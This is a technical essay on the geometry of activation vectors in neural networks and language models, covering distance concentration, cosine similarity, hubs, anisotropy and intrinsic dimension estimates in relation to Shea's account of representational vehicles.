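If *y* is spread evenly between 0 and 2 and every *aᵢ* is 1, this value is 0.8 without noise and 0.26 with noise of variance 1. Neither is close to zero, so distances do not concentrate. But if the factor affects only a fixed number of coordinates while noise affects all of them, the ratio of noise to signal grows without limit as the number of dimensions increases, and the value is zero.

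Having many factors doesn't necessarily make distances concentrate either. In one simulation, Durrant and Kabán raised both the number of factors and the number of coordinates to 1,000, with factors whose effects overlapped, and the distances stayed spread out. In another, independent factors acted along perpendicular directions, and distances did concentrate as the number of factors grew. A layer that combined many independent features of similar strength along nearly perpendicular directions would resemble this second simulation.

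In real data also, dimension alone is a poor predictor of how much closer the nearest neighbour is than the average point. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (He, Kumar and Chang, 2012) divides the average distance by the distance to the nearest neighbour in several collections of 95,000 image descriptions. The ratio was 1.78 for descriptions with 384 numbers, almost all of them non-zero, and 4.81 for colour histograms with 1,382 numbers, of which only 2.7% were non-zero.

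He and colleagues also showed that contrast rises with the number of data points, though slowly in many dimensions. Durrant and Kabán found much more concentration in gene-expression data than in text, but the number of data points may explain part of that difference. Their gene collections had between 25 and 72 samples, while one of the text collections had 1,740 documents.

### Two clusters in 4,096 dimensions

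Neighbour distances can fail even when clusters remain separable. For example, suppose two clusters lie in *d* = 4,096 dimensions, the width of Llama-3.1-8B, with their centres *D* = 10 apart. Each cluster is a Gaussian cloud in which every coordinate varies independently around the centre with a variance of 1.

For two members of the same cluster, the difference on each coordinate has a variance of 2, so their squared distance averages 2*d* = 8,192. For members of different clusters it averages 2*d* + *D*² = 8,292. Typical distances are therefore 90.5 within a cluster and 91.1 between clusters. Individual distances of both kinds vary by about 1 from pair to pair, which is more than the difference between the two typical values. In a sample of 1,000 points from each cluster, a query's nearest neighbour would be about 88 away and the farthest point about 94.

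Suppose a researcher takes *n* known members of each cluster, averages them, and assigns a new point to the cluster with the closer average. The new point's squared distance to the wrong average exceeds its squared distance to the right one by *D*² on average. Random variation in this difference comes from three sources, which appear in order under the square root:

$$z=\frac{D^2}{\sqrt{4D^2\left(1+\frac1n\right)+\frac{8d}{n}+\frac{4d}{n^2}}}$$

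The first term is variation along the line joining the centres. The next is chance agreement between the new point's noise and the noise left in the averages, and the last is chance variation in how far the averages lie from their centres. The success rate is approximately the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

With *n* = 1, the researcher compares the new point with one member of each cluster, *z* is 0.45, and the assignment is right about 67% of the time. With *n* = 10 it is right about 95% of the time, and with *n* = 100 it is wrong about once in 9,000 cases. If the researcher knows the true centres, both terms that contain *d* disappear, *z* is *D*/2 = 5, and the assignment is wrong about 3 times in 10 million. In two dimensions with the same *D*, the assignment would be right more than 99.9% of the time even with *n* = 1.

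Comparing a point with the average of each cluster identifies its cluster more reliably than finding its single nearest neighbour. With 1,000 examples from each cluster, an approximate calculation suggests that the nearest neighbour comes from the right cluster about 90% of the time, while comparison with the averages would almost never be wrong. High-dimensional data also tend to contain hubs, points that are among the nearest neighbours of far more points than average, which can make individual neighbours even less reliable.

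Shea's procedure for finding clusters starts from the distance between every pair of vectors, which would provide very little information in this example. A layer may therefore separate the categories even if a researcher finds no groups in a table of pairwise distances. Shea's modest version, which takes the centres of clusters as basic, would work much better here, although someone would still have to find the centres.

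The example is deliberately unfavourable, because 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions contribute only noise. If the points varied in only 50 dimensions, one member of each cluster would give the right answer more than 99% of the time. Hinneburg and colleagues recommend choosing the relevant dimensions before searching for a neighbour. They add that these dimensions may differ from one query to the next, in which case no single metric is right for the whole space.

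### The same network in different coordinates

Rescaling a unit can change which activation vectors are nearest neighbours without changing the network's output. For example, a layer of two units might produce the activation vectors A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (0, 2). A's nearest neighbour is B, at a distance of 1, while C is 2 away. If we multiply the first unit's activation by 5 and divide the next layer's weights on it by 5, the next layer gets the same totals as before, so the network's output is unchanged on every input. But B is now at (5, 0), so A's nearest neighbour is C.

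Whether a network could produce the rescaled activations depends on its units. A ReLU unit sets negative totals to zero, and multiplying its incoming weights and bias (the constant it adds) by 5, or by any other positive number, multiplies its activation by the same number. A researcher can therefore rescale each unit of a ReLU layer separately. This does not work with tanh units, because multiplying the total by 5 does not multiply the activation by 5. Tanh units allow only a flip of sign, which does not change any distances.

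Transformers are more complicated because they normalise their vectors. Each layer reads from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. In Llama models, a layer first divides this vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. The division cancels any factor common to all coordinates, but multiplying only one coordinate by 5 would change the root mean square and hence the output. The weights can also compensate for a rotation of the whole stream if the gains are first merged into the weights that follow them. Common factors and rotations preserve the order of distances, so they cannot make the nearest neighbour in the residual stream switch between B and C.

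In other parts of the same transformer, distances and angles can change without changing what the model computes. After the normalization gains, a researcher can rescale each coordinate separately by changing its gain and adjusting the weights that follow. An attention head allows more freedom, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out. The head uses queries and keys only through their dot products, and multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by the transpose of its inverse leaves every dot product unchanged. Llama and many other models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which reduces the freedom to a separate rotation and rescaling of each pair of coordinates. These can still change distances and angles.

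| Where the vector is | Changes that the weights can absorb | Nearest neighbours and cosine similarities |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden layer of ReLU units | A separate positive factor for each unit; reordering the units | Can change |
| Hidden layer of tanh units | Flipping the sign of a unit; reordering the units | Stay the same |
| Residual stream, with Llama's normalisation | Rotations; one factor common to all coordinates | Stay the same |
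| After normalisation and gains | A separate factor for each coordinate | Can change |
| Queries and keys | Any invertible matrix, or fewer with rotation by position | Can change |

Some older transformers, including GPT-2, also subtract the average of the coordinates when they normalise. Every later layer therefore ignores any amount added equally to all coordinates, so the weights could add any such amount without affecting the output. Distances in the residual stream of these models are reliable only after the researcher subtracts the average too.

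These results limit Shea's suggestion that closeness in a layer can be judged relative to the volume that the layer's points fill. This corrects for any change that multiplies all distances by the same factor. When only the first coordinate grows fivefold, the volume also grows fivefold, but dividing every distance by the same number doesn't change their order, so B doesn't become the nearest neighbour again. One could instead divide each coordinate by its own spread. Rescaling a unit would then leave the distances unchanged, but B and C would be equally far from A. The method would also give as much weight to a unit that barely affects the next layer as to one that affects it strongly.

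Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights and that the distances under those weights are facts about the trained network. But they hold that a quantity that differs between two sets of weights with identical outputs is not a property of the function the network computes. Attributing it to anything more general than the particular network requires showing that it recurs across training runs. Shea's conditions on a vehicle require this generality.

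Weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights, pushes each ReLU unit toward the scale at which its incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. This could make distances fairly stable from one training run to the next. But the penalty sets the same balance whatever the unit responds to, so it gives no reason to think that the distances reflect similarities of content.

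Some facts about location do not depend on the coordinates. When an invertible matrix stretches a layer, the boundaries move with the points, so each vector stays in the same one of Azhar's polytopes. Two groups that a flat boundary separates remain separable. In the Gaussian example, the best possible error rate would still be 3 in 10 million after any such stretching, but the clouds would no longer be round, and choosing the closer centre might no longer achieve that rate.

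### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity ignores length, so multiplying all coordinates by the same factor does not change it, but multiplying just one coordinate can change it a great deal. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of both vectors by 5 raises their similarity to 0.92.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied this problem in recommender systems, which predict what people will watch or buy. Their models assign a vector to each user and each item, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product. If *X* is the table of past choices, the models approximate it by *XAB*ᵀ, where the rows of *XA* are the user vectors and the rows of *B* are the item vectors. One common training objective minimises

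$$\lVert X-XAB^{\top}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert^2$$

The training objective depends on the matrices *A* and *B* only through their product *AB*ᵀ. Multiplying each column of *A* by a nonzero number and dividing the matching column of *B* by the same number therefore leaves the predictions and the quality of the solution unchanged, but can change the cosines. When the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one choice of these numbers makes the cosine between any two different items exactly 0.

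A different objective penalises the user vectors and item vectors separately. Its solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not change the cosines. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity. They also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items from five groups. Different permitted scalings gave very different item similarities, even though they avoided extreme scalings.

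"Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?" recommends either training a model directly on cosine similarity if that measure will be used later, or comparing the model's predictions in the original space of items. Its mathematics covers only linear models. The paper predicts similar or worse problems in deep networks, because different layers may have different penalties, but it does not test any.

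*Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) provides separate evidence that cosine similarity can mislead in a language model. The researchers compared cosines between vectors from BERT with human judgements of similarity. The cosines understated the similarity of frequent words, even after the researchers controlled for words with several meanings. They suspect that frequent and rare words have differently shaped regions in the space, a different explanation from arbitrary scaling.

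Another problem is that rescaling an activation can change the cosine between two kinds of direction without changing the network's outputs. In the cat-and-truck network, the difference between the two averages is (−4, 3), and the output unit's weights, which subtract the first activation from the second, are (−1, 1). The cosine between them is 0.99, which suggests that they are almost the same direction. If the first activation is multiplied by five and its weight is divided by five, the outputs stay the same, but the difference between the averages becomes (−20, 3), the weights become (−0.2, 1), and the cosine falls to 0.34.

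Yao and colleagues explain that subtracting one activation vector from another gives a different kind of mathematical object from the weights used to read those vectors, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Converting one into the other requires a metric. They cite published work that compares steering vectors (which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour) with probe weights in this way, and recommend that researchers state the metric they assume.

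### The causal inner product

Perhaps meaning can determine the right metric where training doesn't. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) developed this idea for the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far into a vector *λ*, and has a vector *γ* for each possible next word. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(*λ*ᵀ*γ*). Multiplying every *γ* by an invertible matrix *A* and every *λ* by the transpose of *A*'s inverse leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so Park and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect ordinary angles between word vectors to be meaningful.

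This conclusion is slightly too strong for an actual transformer. Its final vectors are normalised, so its weights can't produce the version for every possible *A*, and weight decay again favours some versions over others. But models that don't share their word vectors between input and output can still rescale each coordinate of the final vectors separately, which can change the angles between them.

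Park and colleagues choose a metric by considering which concepts can vary independently of each other. English-or-French and male-or-female can, because all four combinations exist ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). English-or-French and English-or-Russian can't, since a word can't be French and Russian at once. They replace the dot product with a causal inner product, defined so that the directions of any two independently varying concepts are perpendicular. This inner product also matches the direction that measures a concept with the direction that changes it.

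Finding such a product directly would require the directions of a great many concepts. Park and colleagues therefore assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the value of one concept is uncorrelated with the value of any other that can vary freely of it. This leads to a formula based on Σ, the covariance matrix of the word vectors:

$$\langle\gamma,\gamma'\rangle_C=\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma'$$

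*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) describes an equivalent method, which is to multiply every word vector by Σ^(−1/2) and then use the ordinary dot product. Statisticians call this multiplication whitening, because the transformed vectors vary equally in all directions. If a matrix *A* stretches the word vectors, Σ changes to match and the dot product stays the same, which solves the problem of arbitrary coordinates at this step of the model.

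It is more doubtful whether the new inner product captures meaning. Park and colleagues found that, in Llama 2, concepts that can vary independently were close to perpendicular under this product. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to more than 900 concepts, such as "animal" and "mammal". Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues replied in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) that whitening makes nearly everything look perpendicular.

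Whitening any three points in two dimensions, such as A, B and C from the earlier example, makes them equally far apart, as long as they don't lie on a line. More generally, with at least as many dimensions as words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. Real vocabularies are too large for this, but random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

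Golechha and colleagues repeated the sequel's experiments with different materials on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, though the researchers had expected them to point the opposite way. Nonsense categories, including one with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", showed the same geometry as real ones, and so did random word vectors from an untrained model.

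The test with emotions is the weakest of these, because words for joy and sadness have much in common and need not be opposites in every respect. The tests with nonsense categories and untrained vectors are stronger, because they show that the perpendicular directions could have appeared without the model learning anything. Near-perpendicular concepts are therefore poor evidence for the causal inner product, though it may still be a reasonable metric.

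Researchers still use this inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the transformed space, and *When Language Representations Interact* applies the inner product to pairs of languages, treating values near zero as a sign that two languages are approximately separable and larger values as a sign that they are associated. Given the results of Golechha and colleagues, values near zero are expected by default, so the larger values are probably more informative.

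### Measuring distance by its effect

Another option is to measure how much replacing one activation vector with another affects the network. If the next layer multiplies its input by weights *W*, the distance between *a* and *a*′ can be the length of *W*(*a* − *a*′). Suppose the next layer adds each vector's two activations. Replacing A with B changes the total by 1, and replacing A with C changes it by 2. After the fivefold rescaling, B is at (5, 0) but the weight on its first coordinate is 0.2, so the change is still 1 and B remains A's nearest neighbour.

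Yao and colleagues derive a distance of this kind for the keys in an attention head:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2=E\!\left[\left(q^{\top}k_1-q^{\top}k_2\right)^2\right]$$

Here *q* is a query, and the average is over the queries the model produces. The squared distance between two keys is the average squared change in the dot product with a query when one key replaces the other. The paper applies this distance to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute the same function, whereas a rule based on the new distance would discard the same tokens under both. The paper does not test whether the new rule would work better.

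One can also measure the effect on the model's final output. Let *p* be the list of probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, and *J* the matrix that describes how the scores behind those probabilities respond to small changes in the activations. For a small change *δ* in the activation vector, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another, is approximately

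$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}J^{\top}\left(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\right)J\,\delta$$

This quantity is the same in any coordinates, because *J* changes to compensate for *δ*, but it varies from place to place. When there are only two possible tokens, the term in brackets weights a change in their relative score by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of one of them. The weight is 0.25 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. The same change in score therefore counts about 25 times as much near a boundary as deep inside a region. A researcher comparing two distant vectors would have to add up small steps along a path or compare the outputs directly.

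The result also depends on which effect one measures. The distance between (1, 4) and (101, 104) is zero when measured at the cat-and-truck network's output unit. A measure based on the final output would treat any two states that lead to the same answer as identical, even if they reach it in different ways. A measure based on the next layer keeps more of these differences, but some of them may not affect anything later.

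If Shea adopted such a metric, "nearby" would mean "treated alike", and his claim that the network treats nearby vectors alike would be true by definition. The claim could then no longer support his choice of vehicle. An explanation of the network's correct answers would have to rest on what the members of a cluster have in common in the world, and on whether new inputs with the same property fall into the same cluster.

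## Distances measured in trained networks

The theorems about distance describe points drawn at random, whereas training moves activation vectors to wherever they help the network give the right output. Measurements on trained language models still show that distances between activation vectors lose contrast, and that some vectors are among the nearest neighbours of hundreds of others with unrelated meanings. However, the comparison a language model makes when it predicts the next token keeps its contrast.

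### How hubs arise

Suppose a researcher lists the *k* nearest neighbours of every point in a data set. The *k*-occurrence of a point, *N*ₖ, is the number of lists on which it appears. The average over all points is *k*, because *n* points produce *n* lists with *k* entries each. A hub is a point whose *k*-occurrence is far above this average.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, measured how lopsided the distribution of *k*-occurrences becomes as dimensions are added. They used its skewness,

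$$S=\frac{E\left[(N_k-\mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of *N*ₖ. Skewness is 0 for a symmetric distribution and high when a few points have very large counts. For 10,000 points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and *k* = 5, it was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100.

The hubs were the points closest to the mean of the data. The rank correlation between a point's *k*-occurrence and its distance from the mean was −0.87 in 100 dimensions, but only −0.05 in three.

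To see why, take 100 independent coordinates, each with a variance of 1. A typical point is 10 away from the mean, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly all the points lie in a thin shell around the mean. The average squared distance from a point to the others is its squared distance from the mean plus 100. This gives a typical distance to other points of 14.1 for an ordinary point and 13.2 for a point two standard deviations closer to the mean, at 8.6.

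That advantage is small, but all the other distances are nearly equal, and a point gets onto a list only if its distance is among the *k* shortest. With 10,000 points and *k* = 5, a rough calculation puts the ordinary point on about one list and the closer point on nearly forty. In three dimensions, most points have nearby neighbours that are closer to them than a point near the mean is. Radovanović and colleagues proved that, for normally distributed data, the gap between the two average distances keeps growing as dimensions are added beyond some number.

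Real data usually form several clusters. In 50 real data sets, none of which consisted of activation vectors, hubs tended to lie near the centre of their own cluster, and less reliably near the mean of all the data. Such a hub can be harmless, because most of the points that have it as a near neighbour may share its category. Across these data sets, the proportion of neighbours with the wrong label had almost no correlation with skewness (−0.08), but a correlation of 0.85 with a measure of how often different categories shared a cluster. Hubs therefore seem to do the most damage where clusters and categories don't match, since one hub can then give many points the wrong label.

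### Hubs in five language models

Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) looked for hubs in OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. They gave each model three sets of 50,000 contexts, taken from books, Wikipedia articles and a mixed collection of texts. Each context was 20 consecutive words and punctuation marks, beginning and ending at a random place. With *k* = 10, they counted a point as a hub if its *k*-occurrence was at least 100, ten times what it would be if neighbours always listed each other.

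One test measured the Euclidean distances between contexts, each represented by the last layer's vector for its last token. For Pythia on the book extracts, every distance was above 15 and only two were below 20. All five models showed a similar gap between zero and the shortest distance, which Nielsen and colleagues treat as concentration. This criterion is looser than the one in the concentration theorem, where the farthest point is hardly farther away than the nearest. The measured distances varied more than those between random points in 300 dimensions.

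Hubs appeared in every model, from 26 for OLMo on Wikipedia text to 404 for Pythia on the mixed collection. One of Mistral's hubs was on 2,723 of the 50,000 lists. The researchers read examples of the neighbourhoods and found that the hubs had little to do with the contexts whose lists they were on. They call these nuisance hubs, meaning hubs that arise from the geometry without likeness in meaning. One of Pythia's top hubs, for example, is part of an exercise on lowest common multiples. The researchers judged relatedness by reading examples, so the study doesn't show what proportion of a hub's neighbours are unrelated to it.

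The number of units alone cannot explain these hubs, because the layer had 4,096 units throughout training while the number of hubs grew. Pythia had no hubs among contexts after 512 of its 143,000 training steps, between 55 and 77 per set of contexts after 4,000 steps, and between 321 and 484 after 64,000. The hubs must therefore result from how training arranges the vectors.

A second test compared vocabulary vectors, which a language model uses to score possible next tokens. Euclidean distances between these vectors fell within a narrow range in Pythia and OPT, but ranged down to zero in OLMo, Mistral and Llama. Yet each of the five models had between 92 and 219 hubs. One OPT token was among the ten nearest neighbours of 49,567 others, almost the whole vocabulary.

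Most of the top hubs were tokens that mean very little, such as line breaks followed by spaces in Pythia, a padding marker in OPT and long runs of block characters in Llama. OLMo's were fragments of words, including "remn" and "supernat". Concentration can't be the whole explanation, since it was absent in three of the models. Differences in vector length may be part of the explanation. When the researchers scaled every vector to length 1, the number of hubs in OLMo fell from 182 to 2, as expected if the hubs were short vectors near the middle of the space, but in Llama it rose from 154 to 157.

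The remaining test used the comparison that the model makes when it predicts. For a context *x* and a token *y*, the researchers defined the distance as

$$d(x,y)=1-p(y\mid x)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to *y* as the next token. In a vocabulary of *v* tokens, the probabilities add up to 1, so the average distance is always 1 − 1/*v*. The variance of the distances is the average of (*p* − 1/*v*)². It can approach zero only if the model gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens in all contexts. Otherwise, Durrant and Kabán's converse theorem rules out concentration. The boundedness condition that their proof needs holds here, because no distance exceeds 1.

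This result is almost automatic, since any useful language model gives some tokens higher probabilities than others. If a model gives one token a probability of 50%, that token is at a distance of 0.5 and nearly all the others are at distances very close to 1. The contrast comes from the few tokens to which the model gives a substantial probability.

The probability distance still produced between 493 and 547 hubs for every combination of model and text, and in each case at least one token was among the top ten predictions for more than 11,000 contexts. But these hubs were tokens such as "the", "and", "in", commas and line breaks, and their *k*-occurrence tended to rise with their frequency in the type of text being tested. For Pythia on the mixed collection, the rank correlation with token frequencies was 0.71 when the frequencies came from that collection and 0.25 when they came from books.

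A model's top prediction was more likely to be right when it was a hub. Pythia's accuracy on the mixed collection was 39% for hubs and 28% for other tokens, and hubs were also more accurate for the other four models and on all three kinds of text. This shows that these hubs reflect a real property of language, but not that being a hub improves a prediction, because common tokens may simply be easier to predict.

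| What is compared | Does the model make this comparison? | Do distances concentrate? | Typical hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts with contexts (Euclidean) | No | Loosely, in all five models | Contexts with unrelated meanings |
| Vocabulary vectors with each other (Euclidean) | No | In Pythia and OPT | Mostly meaningless tokens |
| Contexts with vocabulary (probability) | Yes | No | Frequent tokens, often correct |

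A nuisance hub among contexts is a problem for a researcher who tries to work out what a vector represents by reading its neighbours. If the same arithmetic exercise appears next to thousands of vectors, the researcher learns hardly anything about any of them from seeing it there. The hub does not affect the model's output, because no part of the model looks up the nearest context.

Using the model's formula does not solve the problem. Nielsen and colleagues also took dot products between pairs of contexts and converted them into probabilities, as the model does with contexts and tokens. In OPT and Llama, nine contexts then appeared on practically all 50,000 lists. For each context, the formula assigned a probability close to 1 to that same context, so the other probabilities probably rounded to zero and the software listed the ties in the same order every time. The formula gives meaningful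 neighbours when it compares contexts with tokens because training adjusted those two sets of vectors for that comparison.

A hub can be the nearest neighbour of a vector that is far from everything, including the hub, so a vector's nearest neighbour isn't necessarily near it. This doesn't undermine Shea's claim that nearby vectors have similar effects.

### Large coordinates and cosine similarity

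In language models, cosine similarity can be high even between random pairs of activation vectors, because the vectors are spread unevenly over directions. This unevenness is called anisotropy. If the vectors pointed in all directions equally often, random pairs would have an average cosine of 0. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in the early language models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. In GPT-2, it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

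Anisotropy changes what a given cosine means. Suppose the vectors for one word in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95. If the average for random words is 0.99, the occurrences of that word are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for random words from each measurement.

He described the vectors as filling a narrow cone. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates were responsible for it. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate, so the contribution of coordinate *i* is

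$$\frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

They averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of Wikipedia tokens in four transformers with 768 coordinates per layer. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single vector of 300 numbers.

| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest contributor | Share from the top three |
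|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% |

In XLNet's final layer, one coordinate had an average value of 180. The others averaged about −0.08, with a standard deviation of 0.77. If the large coordinate were exactly 180 for every token, two tokens whose other 767 coordinates were unrelated would still have a cosine similarity of about 0.99.

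The cat-and-truck network would show the same effect if it had a third unit whose activation was 50 for every photograph. The cosine between the cat at (1, 4, 50) and the truck at (5, 1, 50) would be 0.995, up from 0.43 without the third unit. Subtracting the average activations of all six photographs (centring) would set the third coordinate to zero and give a cosine of −0.93. The Euclidean distance is 5 in all three cases because the constants cancel out.

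Now suppose the third activation varies for reasons unrelated to the animal or vehicle, taking the values 40, 60 and 50 for the three cats and the same for the three trucks. The cat at (1, 4, 40) is 20.0 from the cat at (2, 4, 60) but only 5 from the truck at (5, 1, 40). Centring does not change these distances. Standardising, which also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, changes them to 2.50 and 2.73. The other cat is now closer than the truck, but only slightly, because the irrelevant coordinate still counts as much as each of the others.

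Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether the coordinates that contribute most to cosine similarity in trained models shape the pattern of the cosines or, as a large constant coordinate would, raise them all and leave the pattern mostly intact. They removed these coordinates and recalculated the cosines. In BERT's layer 11, the cosines without the top coordinate explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original ones, and in XLNet's last layer they explained 2.8%. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% without the top coordinate but only 23% without the top three. In these layers, a ranking of tokens by cosine similarity depended mainly on one to three of the 768 coordinates.

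The coordinates that dominated the cosines mattered much less to the models' predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. The researchers tested this by setting one coordinate at a time to zero and measuring how much the predicted probabilities changed. They recommend standardising, and report that it brings cosine similarities closer to human judgements of word similarity in all layers.

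Standardising each coordinate is a sensible check, but the result depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the residual stream of a Llama model leaves its outputs unchanged if the weights are adjusted to compensate. Such a rotation could spread one large coordinate over thousands of small ones, which would change the similarities measured after standardising. Similarities measured after centring alone would stay the same, because rotation preserves the angles between centred vectors.

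The average cosine varies among newer models. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared last-token vectors from different prompts and found an average cosine of about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B. These averages changed little from layer to layer before the last layer. They also cite other work in which the cosines between tokens of the same prompt rose through the layers of Llama. The average cosine therefore depends on which vectors are compared as well as on the model.

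Very large values also occur in newer models. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* and other studies call them massive activations. If they occur on only a few tokens, standardising can hide the differences among the other tokens. For example, suppose a coordinate has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on 999 tokens, and a value of 1,000 on one more. Its overall standard deviation is about 32, so dividing by it makes the differences among the 999 tokens about 32 times smaller. A researcher would have to set aside the exceptional token before calculating the standard deviation.

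### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

Researchers usually estimate intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, from the distances between neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of points within it on a line, quadruples the number on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 2ᵈ in *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, the radius therefore has to grow only slightly to include one more point, so the second-nearest neighbour is hardly farther away than the nearest.

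The TwoNN method uses this ratio. If *ρⱼ* is the distance from point *j* to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest, the estimate is

$$\hat d=\left[\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\rho_j\right]^{-1}$$

If second neighbours are always 10% farther away than first neighbours, the estimate is 10.5. If they are 1% farther away, it is about 100. A high estimate therefore means that the first and second neighbours are almost equally far away. A related method, Gride, compares more distant neighbours, such as the 64th with the 32nd, to describe the data on a larger scale.

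Estimates of intrinsic dimension come out too low when the true dimension is high. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN and a similar estimator underestimated the dimension by more as it grew. Embedding the balls in a higher-dimensional space made little difference to the estimates.

In many image and language networks, the estimated dimension rises through the early layers and falls again later. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng et al., 2025) interprets the high-dimensional layers of language models as a phase in which abstractions form. Schulte and Rügamer found the same early rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, using 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. All the layers had 4,096 units, so width could not explain the rise.

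They argue that the true intrinsic dimension cannot have risen. They define it by how the share of the data inside a ball around a point shrinks as the ball's radius approaches zero. Almost every standard layer has a limit *L* on how much it can stretch distances, at least for bounded inputs. A ball of radius *r* in one layer therefore ends up inside a ball of radius *Lr* in the next, which contains at least as much of the data. Multiplying the radius by a constant makes no difference in the limit, so the dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next. For language models, the true dimension is zero at every layer, because there are only countably many finite texts and each one produces separate points.

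This shows that the estimates do not track intrinsic dimension in the strict sense. The rise can still be meaningful, because the estimates describe the data at the scale of neighbouring points, which is never zero. For example, 1,000 points might lie on a strip 100 units long and 0.001 wide. Neighbours are about 0.1 apart, almost entirely along the strip, so the estimate is close to 1. If the next layer stretches the width by a factor of 100,000, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The strict dimension of the surface is 2 in both layers, but the change matters to anyone who uses nearest neighbours.

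Schulte and Rügamer traced the rise to the neighbour distances. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. If a first neighbour moves from 10 to 20 units away and a second from 11 to 21, their ratio falls from 1.10 to 1.05 and the estimate rises from 10.5 to 20.5. They connect the growth in distances with the vectors becoming longer from layer to layer. Longer vectors can't fully explain the rise in the estimate, because doubling every vector would double both distances and leave their ratio unchanged.

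They also calculated how evenly the variance of the vectors was spread over perpendicular directions. If *pᵢ* is the share of the variance along direction *i*, this measure is the entropy

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is zero when all the variance lies along one direction and highest when the variance is spread equally across all directions. In both language models and image networks, it rose and fell through the layers much as the dimension estimates did. Schulte and Rügamer suggest interpreting the estimates as a sign of how evenly the variance is spread. The evidence is that the curves look similar, but this is a weaker claim than saying the intrinsic dimension changes, and it fits their theorem.

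### Whether low intrinsic dimension makes distances reliable

Low intrinsic dimension reduces hubs. Across the 50 data sets in *Hubs in Space*, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with estimated intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with the number of coordinates. The researchers also shuffled each coordinate's values among the points, which destroys the relations between coordinates and raises the intrinsic dimension. In a set of 2,000 handwritten digits with 216 coordinates and an estimated intrinsic dimension of 8.5, shuffling raised the skewness from 0.8 to 5.5.

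Removing surplus coordinates does not have the same benefit. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2009), in *Nearest Neighbors in High-Dimensional Data*, reduced several data sets with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. The skewness stayed roughly constant until only a few directions were left, about as many as the intrinsic dimension. Reducing the data beyond that point starts to lose information.

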